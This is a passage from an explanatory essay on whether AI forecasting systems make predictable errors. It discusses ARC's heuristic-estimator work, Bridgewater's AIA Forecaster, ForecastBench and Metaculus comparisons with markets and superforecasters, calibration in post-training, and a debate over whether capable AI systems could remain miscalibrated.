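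The second estimate can come from a recalibration rule (such as "replace 80% with 70%"), from the model's answer to a linked question (such as 1 minus its credence in "not A"), or from another forecaster. In each case the observer has to choose the correction on some questions and score it on others, because a correction chosen and scored on the same questions nearly always seems to help.

### The principle of unpredictable errors

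The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to define this idea for mathematical estimates. Its paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* concerns hypothetical programs that estimate a quantity from arguments about it, without computing it in full. One such quantity is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Someone who has computed none of these digits should guess 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. The sixth decimal digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, and learning this should raise the estimate to 90.5.

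ARC's principle is that such a program should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors. If $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ is the estimate of $Y$ given a set of arguments $\Pi$, and $\Pi'$ is a part of that set, one way to write this is

$$G\bigl(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\bigr) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

The program's estimate of its own better-informed estimate must equal its current one, as in the martingale property. But a program could cheat by recognising questions about its own later estimates and repeating its current answer. ARC therefore also tried a check from outside, averaged over many quantities $Y$:

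$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi))\,X\bigr] = 0,$$

where $X$ is anything that might predict the error. With $p$ for the estimate, $y$ for the quantity and $q - p$ for $X$, this is the forecasting test above.

The choice of $X$ matters. Suppose $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent random numbers that average zero. As an estimate of $Y$, $3c_2$ is right on average and its errors are unrelated to its value, but an observer who knows $c_1$ can add $2c_1$ to get $Y$ exactly.

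ARC eventually rejected this condition as a general definition. Finding the right weights for combining even simple estimates can be as hard as problems with no known fast method, which suggests that a system could have all the relevant information but lack the computing time to combine it properly. In another case, the condition ruled out a reasonable estimate and favoured one that could be negative, even though the quantity being estimated could not. The right definition remains an open question, but researchers can still use the condition to test forecasts against a few predictors at a time.

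### Forecasts too close to 50%

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, mainly on OpenAI's o3. Ten copies of the model search the news and forecast separately, and a supervisor model investigates their disagreements. The system then multiplies the log odds of the resulting forecast by $\sqrt{3}$, which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%.

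The researchers took the number $\sqrt{3}$ from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their questions. Using it to correct the ten-forecast average lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on 498 questions from ForecastBench. Anyone who knew the rule could therefore have predicted that the averages would be too close to 50%. When the researchers instead fitted the strength of the correction to a different set of questions, the score improved by a little over half as much.

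Alur and colleagues say that language models hedge, probably because of preference training. The models sometimes assign a 95% probability to an event that is certain, with the explanation that unexpected things might happen. This hedging seems to conflict with the overconfidence that Nel found in single forecasts on Kalshi questions.

Averaging may explain part of the difference. Suppose two runs find separate pieces of evidence, each of which justifies 75%. Their average is 75%, but the two pieces together could justify 90%. This also happens when people's forecasts are combined. For the median forecast of a group of superforecasters (people with a record of exceptional accuracy), the best multiplier in hindsight was 1.72, almost exactly $\sqrt{3}$. Preference training can't have caused the superforecasters' result. The best multiplier for the AI system was higher, at 2.27, so some of the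 hedging may come from the model itself.

### Combining forecasts with market prices

Alur and colleagues also tested their system on 322 prediction markets, forecasting each at five dates. The market forecasts were more accurate than the system's, but the best combination of the two gave the system a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone on questions not used to fit the weights. The table compares this combination with other corrections, including Yuan and colleagues' method for reconciling linked forecasts.

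| Forecast | What the observer adds | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten runs, 498 questions | Fixed push away from 50% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| AIA Forecaster, 322 markets | Market price | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| Market price, same markets | AIA Forecaster's forecast | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| AIA Forecaster, 76 ForecastBench market questions | Market price | 0.075 | 0.079 |
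| GPT-5.1, ForecastBench | Linked forecasts and their reasons | 0.152 | 0.138 |

On the 322 markets, neither the system nor the market was efficient relative to someone who could see both forecasts. The formula above implies that the forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points, so that person would have had a lot of disagreement to use.

In the fourth row, adding the market price made the AI's forecasts worse. This is weak evidence of the AI's success, because the system had probably already used the price. Its score of 0.075 matches that of a version whose prompt contained the price, and the system scored 0.085 without it.

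These tests were retrospective, so the search engine could reveal what happened later. The researchers estimate that 1.65% of their search results did so, and pessimistic assumptions about the affected questions barely changed the scores. In a live test on 64 markets, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the sample was too small to show which was better. Without search, the system scored 0.361, worse than always answering 50%. A model without access to the news is therefore far from efficient relative to someone who can read it.

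Models can also fall behind the market shortly before a question resolves. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5 had about the same Brier score as Kalshi's prices (0.184 and 0.187) and a lower calibration error (4.2 points compared with 6.9). Several models did better than the market when the outcome was far off, but the market did better in the last hours because its prices reflected breaking news faster than the models' forecasts did. Betting on GPT-5's forecasts would have returned 94 cents per dollar staked, so its disagreements with the market were not accurate enough to make money.

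A larger comparison is less favourable to the models. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, tested 527 entries against market prices. It found 442 significantly less accurate than the price and none significantly more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as the price that forecasters saw, but the scoring uses a price from ten days later, which is more accurate. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the price that forecasters saw, so most of these systems were inefficient relative to that simple rule.

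### Parity with human forecasters

Comparisons with people are more favorable to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

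But the human forecasts date from 2024 and cover different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment objects that the human baseline stays fixed while AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

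Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
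| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the parity holds only for the best systems.

AI systems did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), they took first, second and fifth place in the summer edition, the first that an AI had won. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that the startup Mantic came second to another bot, laertes. Luck affects who wins a single contest with many entrants, so Wilson's series of team comparisons is better evidence of a trend.

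Even when a model is as accurate as a person, averaging their forecasts can improve on both. If both have a Brier score of 0.11 and they typically disagree by 20 percentage points, the average of their forecasts scores 0.10, so the model is not efficient relative to the person. Metaculus could test for efficiency by averaging the professionals' forecasts with the bots' and checking whether the result beats the bots alone.

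### The case for convergence

Better forecasts leave less error for anyone to predict. For an observer with information $I$, which includes the forecast, the Brier score splits into

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[y \mid I] - p)^2\bigr]}_{\text{error the observer could remove}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid I)\bigr]}_{\text{error the observer could not remove}}.$$

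The first, removable part of the score can't be larger than the whole score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best models' score on ForecastBench fell from 0.117 to 0.102 in about a year. This limit is loose, however, because with a score of 0.10, the removable part could be anything from zero to 0.10.

Developers can also build in any correction they know about. Once the AIA Forecaster multiplies its log odds by $\sqrt{3}$, an observer who knows only that rule can't use it to improve the forecast. Startups can find errors quickly by giving a system only the news available before a past event, comparing its forecast with the outcome and trying again. People can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know. Several of the underlying skills, including belief updating and handling negation, also tend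 to improve with model size.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) discusses whether the best humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If they are, a model could stop improving simply because it has become efficient. A 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues, which could mean that most of the remaining error was chance. The post nevertheless puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best humans. A model's score alone wouldn't show that it had become efficient, but a series of failed attempts to improve its forecasts would be good evidence.

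### Why convergence might stall

Much of post-training does not aim for calibration, since a reward for correct answers alone does not reward a model for stating honest probabilities. Adding a Brier term to the reward improves calibration, but in Damani and colleagues' experiments the improvement carried over only partly to new tasks.

Another obstacle is that a model in one chat has no access to the estimates it gave in a separate chat. A more capable model may give more similar estimates in both, but they may still conflict. Fixing this reliably requires a shared record of forecasts or a program that reconciles them.

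Progress may also depend on having questions that developers can grade. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) points to conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash would be if a certain party won the election. These are harder to grade because the condition often never comes true. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts the author consulted expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

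*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) uses 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026. It estimates that frontier models add almost no information to a liquid market's price and that the amount does not rise with scale. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The preprint is self-published, and its figures for human forecasters come from a single round. Its finding also seems to conflict with the AIA result, though a specialised system that runs many searches could add information where an ordinary model doesn't.

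The case for convergence is therefore strongest for questions with quick, clear outcomes and for systems whose developers optimise for accuracy. It is much weaker for an ordinary chatbot asked about a medical decision or a distant event, where nobody may ever score the answer.

### Can a language model be ideally rational?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that no amount of scaling can remove these failures. A language model selects words by their probability given a prompt. Goldstein contends that such a system's credences must be incoherent, exposing it to a Dutch book, and that its preferences must be circular, so that it would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A again. He reasons that picking the most probable description of an action is structurally different from picking the action with the highest expected value.

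Even if this is right, it has little bearing on efficiency in practice. Ideal rationality requires perfect coherence on every question, whereas efficiency depends on what an observer knows. An observer can exploit a conflict between two forecasts only after seeing both, so the argument would rule out exact efficiency relative to someone who asks both questions. But it sets no minimum on the size of the error. If a model's credences in an event and its complement sum to 102%, making them coherent lowers their combined squared error by only 0.0002. Goldstein's argument also concerns next-word prediction by itself, and a system can pass a model's forecasts through a program that makes them coherent before anyone sees them.

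### Can a system be very capable and still inefficient?

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether a system could be capable enough to cause a catastrophe and still make errors that people can predict. Those who think it could point out that such a system needn't be better than humans at everything. For example, a system that predicts blood-test results from symptoms could collect past cases, measure its own bias and correct for it. But it might not do this if the data were expensive to obtain, if people could spot the relevant pattern from fewer examples, or if the question had never seemed worth the effort. One proponent estimates a roughly 30% chance that the first systems able to do something on the scale of building a more capable successor will be much worse than humans at learning from mistakes.

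Their opponents accept that a capable system may predict badly where data are scarce, but they find general overconfidence much less plausible. They argue that almost any kind of experiment would reveal it, and that if a person who kept making the same mistake would learn to correct for it, a system able to design its own successor should too.

Both sides thus allow for inefficiency in particular domains, and they disagree about errors that are easy to notice. Current models show that noticing an error isn't enough to correct it. Their overconfidence on *Humanity's Last Exam* has been public since 2025, and lowering every stated confidence would reduce it, yet newer models remain overconfident relative to how often they are wrong. The AIA Forecaster corrects a bias of this kind with one line of arithmetic, but its developers, not the model, chose the correction. A system that recorded its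 own forecasts and corrected them without such help would be much better evidence for the opponents' view.
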